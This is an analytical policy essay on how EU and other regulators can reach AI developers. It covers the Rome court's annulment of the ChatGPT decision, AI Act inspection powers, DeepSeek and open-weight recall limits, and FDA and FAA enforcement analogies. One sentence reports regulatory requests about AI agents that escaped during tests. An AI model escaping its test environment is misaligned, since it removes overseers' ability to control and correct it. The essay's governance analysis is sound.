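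In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had raised ten objections, including one about whether the GDPR applied to it from ChatGPT's launch. The judge decided the case on the first objection alone, which was about which authority could act.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single EU establishment normally deals with that country's authority on matters affecting people in several member states. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary in February 2024, a month after the Garante had opened its penalty case. The Garante sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The judge saw no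 legal basis for that distinction and found that the Garante should have handed over the whole case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

Law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that Ireland will now take up the complaints. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. The clearest example is the leak, which OpenAI had 72 hours to report. That deadline passed before its Irish subsidiary was incorporated. Ireland can probably act on continuing problems, such as the legal basis for training, but there may be no regulator that can act on the leak. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal the first-instance judgment to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land.

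The temporary ban led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, but the fine led to no payment in the three years after the leak. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also credits the 2023 investigations with pushing AI companies to open European offices, which is plausible, but that effect is hard to separate from the companies' wish to sell there. The AI Act closes the gap that the Rome judgment exposed, because the Commission alone enforces the duties on model developers, and opening an office in Dublin wouldn't change that.

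### Models that Europe got late or not at all

Developers can also withhold a model from Europe without being ordered to. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about data-protection law, not the AI Act. A month earlier, Meta had agreed with the Irish data-protection authority to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

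No authority had banned the models. Meta planned to release them in the United Kingdom, which has nearly the same data-protection law, so it was evidently reacting more to how regulators behaved than to the text of the law. It may also have wanted to put pressure on them. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied the multimodal models to people and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that others had built on them, so a Texas firm could sell a Llama image app in Portugal that a Lisbon firm could not build. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed its training plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. The plan had been on hold for almost a year, so the Dublin regulator Meta had to answer to did change the timing and conditions of training.

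The EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot is a better-documented case of a regulator delaying a release. In June 2023 the Irish authority said that Google had not given it an assessment of the privacy risks, and Google postponed the launch. Bard opened in the EU a month later with fuller notices and a way to object.

In June 2024, Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, although the law had not changed. Apple may have needed the time to comply, but the delay also gave it an argument against a law it opposed.

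OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU, Switzerland or the United Kingdom until the end of February 2025. In January 2026 it left out the same countries when it launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using people's medical records. The AI Act doesn't apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it can't be the whole reason for either decision. Data-protection law is a likelier reason, since it is similar in all these countries.

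The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, forecast in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) that large American companies would stay in Europe and mostly comply everywhere. It thought companies would split their products, if at all, because the Act's required evaluations delayed European launches, though it called this incentive "tenuous". Large companies did stay, and the delays above stem mostly from other laws. Those delays also came before the Commission could enforce the Act's model rules, so they are a poor guide to what will happen now that it can.

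Sometimes the developer restricts a model everywhere. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, most of them American, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. These organisations were to use it to repair their systems before others could attack them. Most European companies went without the model, though European law did not cause the restriction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, examined the preview. The Commission could only ask for access, because its power to demand it would not take effect for another four months.

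### What the AI Office can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission three powers, which the AI Office exercises.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the records that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. These records cover the model's design and training data, so a demand about a model on sale in Paris can reveal decisions the developer made in Texas a year earlier.

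Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including the source code. A test through the ordinary API examines the model together with its filters. If the model doesn't write an attack program when asked, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards prevented it. To find out, they may need a version without the safeguards, like the ones developers use in their own tests.

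Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act's duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that the developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

Under these articles, the Commission can request action from a developer, but it cannot switch off a model itself or order internet providers to block it. It relies on the developer to comply and can fine one that does not. Under Article 101, withholding documents, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93 carries the same maximum fine as breaching the duties themselves. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court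 of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Refusing to answer is itself punishable, as *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out, so the Commission can punish a developer for not answering without first proving that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke a copyright rule.

### The requests of 24 August

Three weeks after gaining these powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions.

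The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Many of the published summaries lacked detail.

Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions on safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separate requests in October were about the agents that had escaped during tests.

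Several of these questions cover work done before release. A company protects a model's weights from the day it starts training, often in the same data centres and under the same rules as its unreleased models. If it honestly describes how it guards the model on sale, officials also learn how it guards the next one. Answers about outside evaluators can show whether anyone independent tested the model while the company could still change it.

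If a developer replies that it keeps its weights on an isolated network and that 40 employees can copy them, officials can ask how it chose the 40, whether the same staff have access to unreleased models, and whether anyone has ever copied weights without permission. If the network is not isolated, the developer risks a fine for a misleading answer, which may be easier to prove than a failure to manage risk.

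The company still writes both the answers and the training records, but the AI Office has some sources to check the answers against. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, alongside the one for whistleblowers. These companies see the technical documents that a developer gives its customers and can report gaps. However, the office has only a small staff to read all this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considered the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

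Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the requests less simple than the letters' title suggested. The term comes from EU competition law, where the Commission can start with a simple request and follow it with a binding decision. The AI Office seems to work similarly, since Euractiv reports that a company that ignores the first request gets a second and risks a fine only if it ignores that too.

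### Pressure from Washington

Since early 2025, the American government has threatened to retaliate against EU digital rules. That February, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU urged the Commission not to adopt the draft Code of Practice for AI models. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that have digital taxes or rules.

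The most specific US threats came after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. The US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions, including Mistral, France's leading model developer. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act, from entering the United States.

It is hard to show that this pressure has weakened the rules on models. The Commission approved the Code in 2025, and the duties took effect on schedule. The EU did delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, but European companies had lobbied for the delay too. Pressure may have had less visible effects, such as making officials slower to open cases or keener on dialogue, which outsiders can't easily measure. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders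 in November 2026 to back full enforcement, which suggests that the groups were not taking it for granted. Uuk also notes that Brussels was considering a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections.

A request for documents is unlikely to provoke Washington much, because it costs a company little and resembles demands American investigators have made of the same developers. An order to withdraw an American company's best model from a market of 450 million people would cost the company billions of dollars and might look like protection for Mistral. The US government could then threaten tariffs or, following the precedent of the 2011 airline law, forbid American developers to hand over sensitive records about their models.

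### After a withdrawal

Selling a model to Europeans brings it clearly within the AI Act and lets officials test it, and the developer loses money every day that its European service is off. Italy's order shows that these conditions can bring quick compliance when the demands are cheap to meet. A demand to abandon a model altogether would be harder to enforce, because the developer could stop offering it in Europe and continue everywhere else. The hypothetical developer would still have $40 billion of its $50 billion in revenue.

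Withdrawing a model from the EU could leave Europeans less safe if the danger is an ability such as hacking and the model stays on sale elsewhere. If the Commission had a model withdrawn for being too good at breaking into hospital computers, Europeans could no longer use it for attacks without a VPN, but a criminal in another country could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The hospital's own engineers couldn't use it to find the flaws first. Withdrawal protects Europeans better from harms that arise in using the service, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users or leaks their conversations.

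A withdrawal can still change the model itself if the Commission sets conditions for its return. The developer might add safeguards to regain access, as OpenAI did in Italy, and might find it simpler to keep them for everyone. If the Commission objected to an ability the model acquired in pretraining, however, the developer might have to train a new model, and might prefer to sell Europeans an older one.

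## Open weights: DeepSeek and models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could close ChatGPT in Italy because it runs the model on its own servers. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered its R1 model both as a chatbot that sent users' questions to servers in China and as downloadable weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. European regulators acted against the chatbot within days, but their orders did not affect the downloaded copies.

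### The orders against the app

Italians had been able to use DeepSeek's web chatbot since November 2023, and the company released its mobile app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to PPC Land. Two weeks later the app was near the top of the download charts. On 28 January the Garante, the privacy authority that had banned ChatGPT in 2023, gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what it did with Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The Garante's president told ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether his office was the cause. PPC Land reports that DeepSeek removed the app itself.

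DeepSeek replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The same day, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was definitive, unlike the earlier temporary ban on ChatGPT. The Garante had found that DeepSeek's web version still worked in Italy and that Italians were using it, which was enough to bring the company under the GDPR, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

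In Germany the app stayed in the stores. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to meet the GDPR's conditions for sending personal data to China, stop sending it, or remove the app. DeepSeek did none of these. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, the company had no establishment in the EU, and the commissioner, Meike Kamp, chose not to fine it. A fine might well have gone unpaid, like Clearview's. Instead, on 27 June, Kamp notified Apple and Google under the Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content.

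Such a notice obliges a platform to review the content promptly, but the platform decides whether to remove it. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, the app was still available in August, Google had said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not answered. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complex data-protection disputes, since an app could be illegal in one EU country and available in another. The objection has some force, because Google can't easily find out what Chinese authorities do with DeepSeek's data. But of the companies involved, only Google and Apple had European businesses to lose.

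DeepSeek has cooperated with other regulators. It paused new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy. In Italy, the competition authority closed an investigation after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users that the chatbot can produce false information, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek made these commitments within a year of denying that it was subject to European law. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, whereas keeping Europeans' data out of China would require paying for separate servers and staff.

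The European Commission had announced no AI Act proceedings against DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc reported that day that the cases it was preparing concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission did send requests for information to companies in Asia in August. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to make R1 comply with the Act because the model was on the market before August 2025.

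### Copies on other companies' servers

On 29 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers. Amazon followed a day later. Anyone could also download the weights from Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said about a week after R1's release that developers had published more than 500 modified versions there, which had been downloaded 2.5 million times in total.

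None of these companies broke the Italian order, which covered only DeepSeek's own handling of data. A hospital in Milan that ran R1 on its own computers sent nothing to China, so the Garante's main objection did not apply. The model still had its trained-in political refusals, but the Garante had not objected to those. If it had objected to something in the model itself, such as the ability to give reliable instructions for making a weapon, the order against DeepSeek would have achieved very little.

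R1's files take up roughly 700 gigabytes. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy them in under ten minutes, and a fast home connection of 500 megabits a second can do so in about three hours.

### What the Act waives for open models

The AI Act relieves developers of some duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use. Article 53 waives the duties to keep technical records for the AI Office and to provide documents to companies that build on the model. Article 54 waives the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

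The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly in its 2025 guidelines. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of users. A licence may require users to credit the developer and may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. The developer can sell optional support, but it loses the waiver if the model is available only on its own website and people must pay or watch advertisements to get it.

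R1 appears to qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, because its MIT licence passes the Commission's test and outside estimates put its training at 3 to 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If it does qualify, DeepSeek doesn't have to give the AI Office technical records for R1 or appoint a European representative for it. The Act therefore requires the least contact from a type of developer that officials already find hard to reach.

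The lawmakers reasoned that open models help research and the European economy, and that publication already gives much of the transparency the paperwork is meant to provide. The second reason is convincing for a model's behavior, since outsiders can test the weights freely. It's weaker for how the developer made the model, because outsiders can learn little from the weights about the training data or about dangers the developer noticed and didn't mention.

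Developers based outside the Union that don't qualify must appoint a representative before they place a model on its market. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Officials can therefore learn about violations from someone who has seen some of the paperwork, but a representative such as a Brussels law firm can't alter or delete a model.

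All the waivers end once a model has systemic risk. Openness is a reason to excuse a developer from describing its model, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. The developer must then keep the records, appoint the representative, test the model and reduce its risks, as it would for a closed model. Recital 112 of the preamble says that early notice of a large model is especially important when the developer plans to publish it, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards.

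### Withdrawing a file

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. These are the strongest measures that the Commission can request of a developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

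A developer can only partly withdraw published weights. It can delete the files from its own page and ask other sites to do the same. A recall would require everyone with a copy to delete it, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. The developer also can't disable the copies remotely, and the MIT licence has no clause for revoking permission. Car makers can recall cars with faulty brakes because they have records of the buyers and the buyers want safe brakes, whereas someone who downloaded a model for its skill at hacking has good reason to keep it.

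In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta tried something like a withdrawal by sending takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the weights remained easy to find.

### Meta's European exclusion

A developer can also try to avoid the EU's rules on an open model by excluding Europeans in the licence, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models in 2024 and again with Llama 4 in April 2025.

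Under the guidelines, a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another firm's product avoids the provider's duties only if it has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products that others intend to sell in the EU. Meta's licence permits such products, so if a Texas firm sells a Llama image app in Portugal, Meta would probably still have the provider's duties. To avoid them, Meta would have to forbid such apps as well, and its licensees would lose their European customers.

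Llama would not qualify for the open-source waiver either. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate agreement, and the guidelines list this kind of limit as disqualifying. They also bar developers from discriminating by country of origin when checking who is downloading a model.

Under a complete exclusion, the provider's duties would pass to the Texas firm, which would probably choose another model. The exclusion would be effective against companies with lawyers and customers, but a student in Lyon could still download a copy that someone else had posted.

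### Who is still within reach

Once the weights are public, a regulator can put pressure on companies that host or use the model and on the developer's other business.

Hugging Face has an office in Paris and many European customers, but under the guidelines a developer that uploads a model there remains the provider. Article 93 requests go to providers, so the Commission can't send one to Hugging Face. It would have to use another law, perhaps the Digital Services Act, under which a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. A formal finding that a model breaks the AI Act would be harder for a host to ignore than Berlin's notice was for Google. But ModelScope, an equivalent Chinese site, could keep the files online.

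Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to open models from data centres in Europe. They don't become the provider of a model that is already on the market unless they alter it heavily. The full R1 needs a server with several expensive chips, and many users rent one from a cloud company instead of buying it. If the large cloud companies stopped offering a model, most businesses would stop using it. But criminals could rent a bare server and load the weights themselves, since cloud companies don't routinely inspect what their customers run.

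Companies that build an open model into a product are the easiest to reach. A bank in Vienna whose chatbot runs on R1 must obey data-protection law and the AI Act's rules for AI systems, and Austrian authorities can inspect it. But the bank may not know what it is running. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about firms unknowingly exposing themselves to risk, sometimes through open-source software that relies on Chinese models.

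A regulator's power over a developer can depend on the developer's other business. Meta had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a fine of 3% would come to nearly $5 billion even if Meta earned nothing from Llama. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models openly and also runs shops and data centres in Europe. DeepSeek has no European office, and a fine for a small company could not exceed €15 million even if the Commission found a way to collect it.

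Neither EU regulators nor the developer can do much about a private person with a copy of the model on a home computer, or about a company outside the EU that uses the model and sells nothing in Europe.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

This question split American politics in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reports that Chinese open models were also gaining users abroad, and that people in Silicon Valley began to debate whether the United States should ban them.

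On 24 July a group of American technology companies published an open letter against premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed soon afterwards, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories.

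The letter argued that open models strengthen competition and let organisations keep control of their data instead of depending on a single supplier. It also argued that defenders need models of similar ability to the advanced AI that attackers increasingly use, so that they can find and repair weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It warned that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

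Several signatories would profit from this, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out servers. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and the argument about dependence is stronger in Europe than in America. European companies mostly went without Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because Anthropic chose which organisations could use it, whereas no American company or government could have taken away a model with published weights.

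The letter also concedes the main opposing argument, that a developer has no control over weights once it publishes them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter or switch it off that afternoon. The developer of an open model can't do this to copies that people have already downloaded, so everyone remains exposed to the danger.

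Much of the disagreement depends on whether defenders can make good use of the same model. In computer security they often can. For example, a hospital can use the model to find and repair a software flaw before an attacker exploits it. Defense would be harder if a model helped someone make a dangerous biological virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a good reason to judge models by their abilities instead of restricting all open weights or none.

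Restrictions also work badly if only some developers observe them. If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, blocking one from Paris or California protects almost nobody. If the accusation against Moonshot is right, closed developers can't fully keep their models' abilities to themselves either, because a rival with an account can train on the models' answers.

### Before and after publication

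Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, starting in January, and plans to publish the weights in June. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public site that Europeans can use as placing it on the Union market, even if the download is free. The developer should therefore notify the Commission in January and assess the model's risks before June.

If the developer notifies the AI Office, the Office has about five months to ask questions and to persuade the developer to test the model properly, delay it or publish a weaker version. The Office may not be able to order any of this, because a developer can argue that it isn't yet a provider. If the developer doesn't notify, the Office will probably learn about the model in June, when it is published. A model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations wouldn't require notice.

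In June officials can find out much more easily what the model can do, because they can download it, remove its safeguards and test it without the developer's permission. They can't do this with a closed model. The law also clearly applies by then, but the sanction can no longer change the decision that mattered. A fine might make the developer more careful with its next model, if it has enough business in Europe to care.

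How much the developer could lose in Europe before June matters just as much. A company like Meta stands to lose billions of dollars in advertising revenue and fines, so a credible objection from Brussels could persuade it to keep the weights private. A company that gives its model away and sells nothing in Europe risks very little by publishing.

DeepSeek's decision to publish a model's weights can loosen the rules for other developers. The Code of Practice normally requires signatories to protect the weights of their top-tier models from theft, but it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. If DeepSeek publishes a strong enough model, the Code no longer requires signatories in California to protect the weights of their weaker models.

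## Inspecting the foreign maker: drug factories, airline authorities and a proposal for AI

Anyone can test a published model, but officials who want to know how a company trained it, or which models the company uses internally, need access to the company. Two American agencies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends inspectors into foreign drug factories, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges how well foreign governments supervise their airlines. Neither agency has legal authority abroad, so both rely on foreign companies' wish to sell to Americans.

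### The price of refusing an inspection

American law bans the sale of "adulterated" drugs. The term covers medicines that are contaminated or too weak, and also medicines from a factory that doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, the standards for cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. So a tablet can be adulterated even if a laboratory finds nothing wrong with it.

In 2012 Congress widened the definition of an adulterated drug. According to an FDA notice, it now includes drugs from a factory whose owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses to let inspectors in. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017. The FDA can turn adulterated products away at the border, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the 2012 law also allowed inspectors to detain drugs they believe to be adulterated.

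The FDA can't force a drug factory in Gujarat to admit its inspectors. But if the company refuses, it can't legally sell that factory's drugs in the United States, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that anything was wrong inside. For a company with many American customers, losing those sales would cost far more than admitting the inspectors. The AI Act is weaker because a developer that denies the Commission access to a model risks a fine, but the denial doesn't in itself make the model illegal to sell.

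### Import alerts and Ranbaxy

When the FDA finds serious problems at a foreign plant, it can issue an import alert, under which border staff hold the plant's products without testing them. The FDA can refuse a shipment based on the appearance of a violation alone. The manufacturer then has to show that it has fixed the problems, so it bears the burden of any delay.

The best-known case is Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug maker. In 2005 a former executive, Dinesh Thakur, told the FDA that the company had invented test results to get its generic medicines approved. Inspectors visited two of its Indian plants, and in September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of its drugs. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements, and the company paid $500 million in fines and settlements.

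The FDA's import alert worked without help from an Indian court, while the criminal case depended on Ranbaxy having a business in the United States. But the FDA needed an insider to tell it about the invented data, and it then took three years to block the drugs. Forged results are harder for inspectors to detect than dirty machines because they look much like real ones.

### How often the inspectors come

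The FDA carries out about 3,000 foreign and 12,000 domestic inspections a year across all its products. For drugs alone, it carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in the 2023 fiscal year, 36% fewer than in 2019, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures reported by RAPS. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has listed the FDA's oversight of the global drug supply as a high-risk area since 2009.

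The FDA's main shortage is of staff. Its drug inspection staff had 25 vacancies in November 2021 and 73 in 2023, and a new inspector can need two to three years of training, according to the GAO. In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs. Inspections also depend on travel. Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program* reports that the FDA carried out three foreign drug inspections from March to October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. To fill gaps, the FDA relies on inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts.

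Foreign plants also had time to prepare. They received up to 12 weeks' notice, while most American plants got none, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* notes that no law required this advance notice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*, inspectors sometimes relied on translators supplied by the factory, so they could not be sure what workers had told them.

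The FDA began piloting unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024, 94 of its 114 pilot inspections in India and 16 of its 28 in China had been unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In May 2025 the agency said it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries and clarify when inspectors should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. It said it found serious problems more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance warning. The FDA chooses many sites by risk, so this gap doesn't show how much worse the average foreign plant is. Unnamed officials quoted in Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) said staff cuts had made it harder to keep up with the inspections already required.

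### The cisplatin shortage

Cisplatin is a cheap, decades-old chemotherapy drug for testicular, bladder, lung and other cancers. In 2022, one plant in Gujarat, owned by the Indian company Intas, made about half of the American supply. That November, FDA inspectors found that staff there had shredded quality records and poured acid on some of them.

Intas stopped production, and by spring hospitals were running short. In a survey of leading American cancer centres in May 2023, 70% said they didn't have enough cisplatin. The FDA let a Chinese manufacturer, Qilu, sell a version that the agency had never approved for the American market. When the FDA later put the Intas plant on import alert, it exempted some medicines that were hard to replace.

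The inspection had worked, and the law allowed the FDA to block everything from the plant. But blocking it all would have hurt American patients more than Intas, and the company's managers could see that too. A sanction too harmful for the regulator to use gives a manufacturer little reason to obey. The FDA could threaten Ranbaxy more credibly because other companies made most of the same generics.

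### Mexico's aviation rating

The FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment programme rates a foreign airline's home country, rather than inspecting every foreign airline that flies to the United States. According to the FAA's *Latvia Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2023), the programme assesses whether a country can follow the safety standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Countries that can are rated Category 1, and those that can't are rated Category 2.

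In May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico's safety rating to Category 2 because it had found faults in the country's aviation authority, including its record-keeping and technical expertise. According to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights. The ban on new flights applied to every Mexican airline, including well-run ones.

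The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times to help fix the problems. Mexico improved its aircraft inspections and its medical checks on pilots, according to Airways, and regained Category 1 on 14 September 2023. Holmes (2023), in *Mexico’s Airlines Safety Upgrade May Be The Lift Investors Have Been Waiting*, estimated the Mexican industry's losses at more than $1 billion. Holmes is an investor who was promoting the sector, and the pandemic makes any such estimate uncertain. Still, airlines clearly had a reason to press their government for reform.

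The FAA's lower rating for Mexico was easier to keep in place than a ban on all of Intas's drugs would have been, because existing flights continued and American airlines could still add flights to Mexico. The cost to Mexican airlines grew slowly as demand recovered and they couldn't expand, while American passengers barely noticed. The FAA kept the lower rating for more than two years.

A market regulator could treat AI in a similar way by letting a developer keep selling its current model while refusing its next one. Customers would lose nothing at first, but the developer's losses would grow each month as rivals' models improved. The AI Act has no general measure of this kind, because the Commission acts on one model at a time.

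### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the aviation approach to frontier AI. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree minimum standards for regulating AI and check whether each country meets them. It would certify countries rather than companies. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

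A certified country would have to license large data centres, training runs above a size threshold, and the companies that carry them out. The suggested threshold is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's, and is expected to change as algorithms improve. A company would have to describe its data, training method and hardware before starting a run. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to companies without a licence and report which customers were training frontier models.

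Member countries would then ban imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, if the AI came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to that country. If Japan were a member, a washing-machine maker in Turin could lose the right to sell its machines there by designing their motors with a model trained in an uncertified country, which would give it a good reason to choose another model.

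The licence would apply to training itself, whether or not the company ever sold the model. It would therefore cover an internal research model in Texas, even if the company sold nothing to Europeans and the AI Act couldn't reach it. American regulators would inspect the company. If the United States failed to supervise it, the import bans would apply to every American developer, including those that sell widely in Europe, which would press Washington to act.

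### Why governments might join

Countries would join to keep their access to foreign markets, and members would find it harder to avoid imposing sanctions. Governments often leave the cost of punishing a rule-breaker to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that didn't enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. They concede that this would be harder to negotiate, and that the departure of one key market could lead others to leave in turn.

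Countries with frontier laboratories would inspect those laboratories themselves, so fewer foreigners would see trade secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies instead of building an agency. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could begin and others join later.

The proposal cites the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The task force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, found 76% of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But a country can pass the required laws without catching many launderers, and the proposal notes that the task force's effect is hard to measure. The proposal also cites the fall in airline accidents since ICAO was founded in 1944, but better aircraft explain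 much of that fall.

### Detection, trade law and dependence

The ban on goods made with AI would be the hardest part to enforce. Customs officers can't tell by inspecting a washing machine which AI model helped design its motor. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to certified timber, where auditors follow the wood from forest to shop, and note that digital files can carry marks of origin. But a company can retype an AI's suggestion and leave no mark. They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The scheme would work much better for chatbots and API access, because officials only need to know where the developer trained the model, and a large training run needs a data centre that its home government can inspect.

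The proposal argues that such bans appear compatible with World Trade Organization rules. The agreements on goods and services let governments protect life and health if they don't discriminate arbitrarily, and both have exceptions for national security. But the United States lost *Shrimp-Turtle* partly because it barred shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used turtle-safe methods. A careful developer in an uncertified country could make a similar complaint, or persuade its government to.

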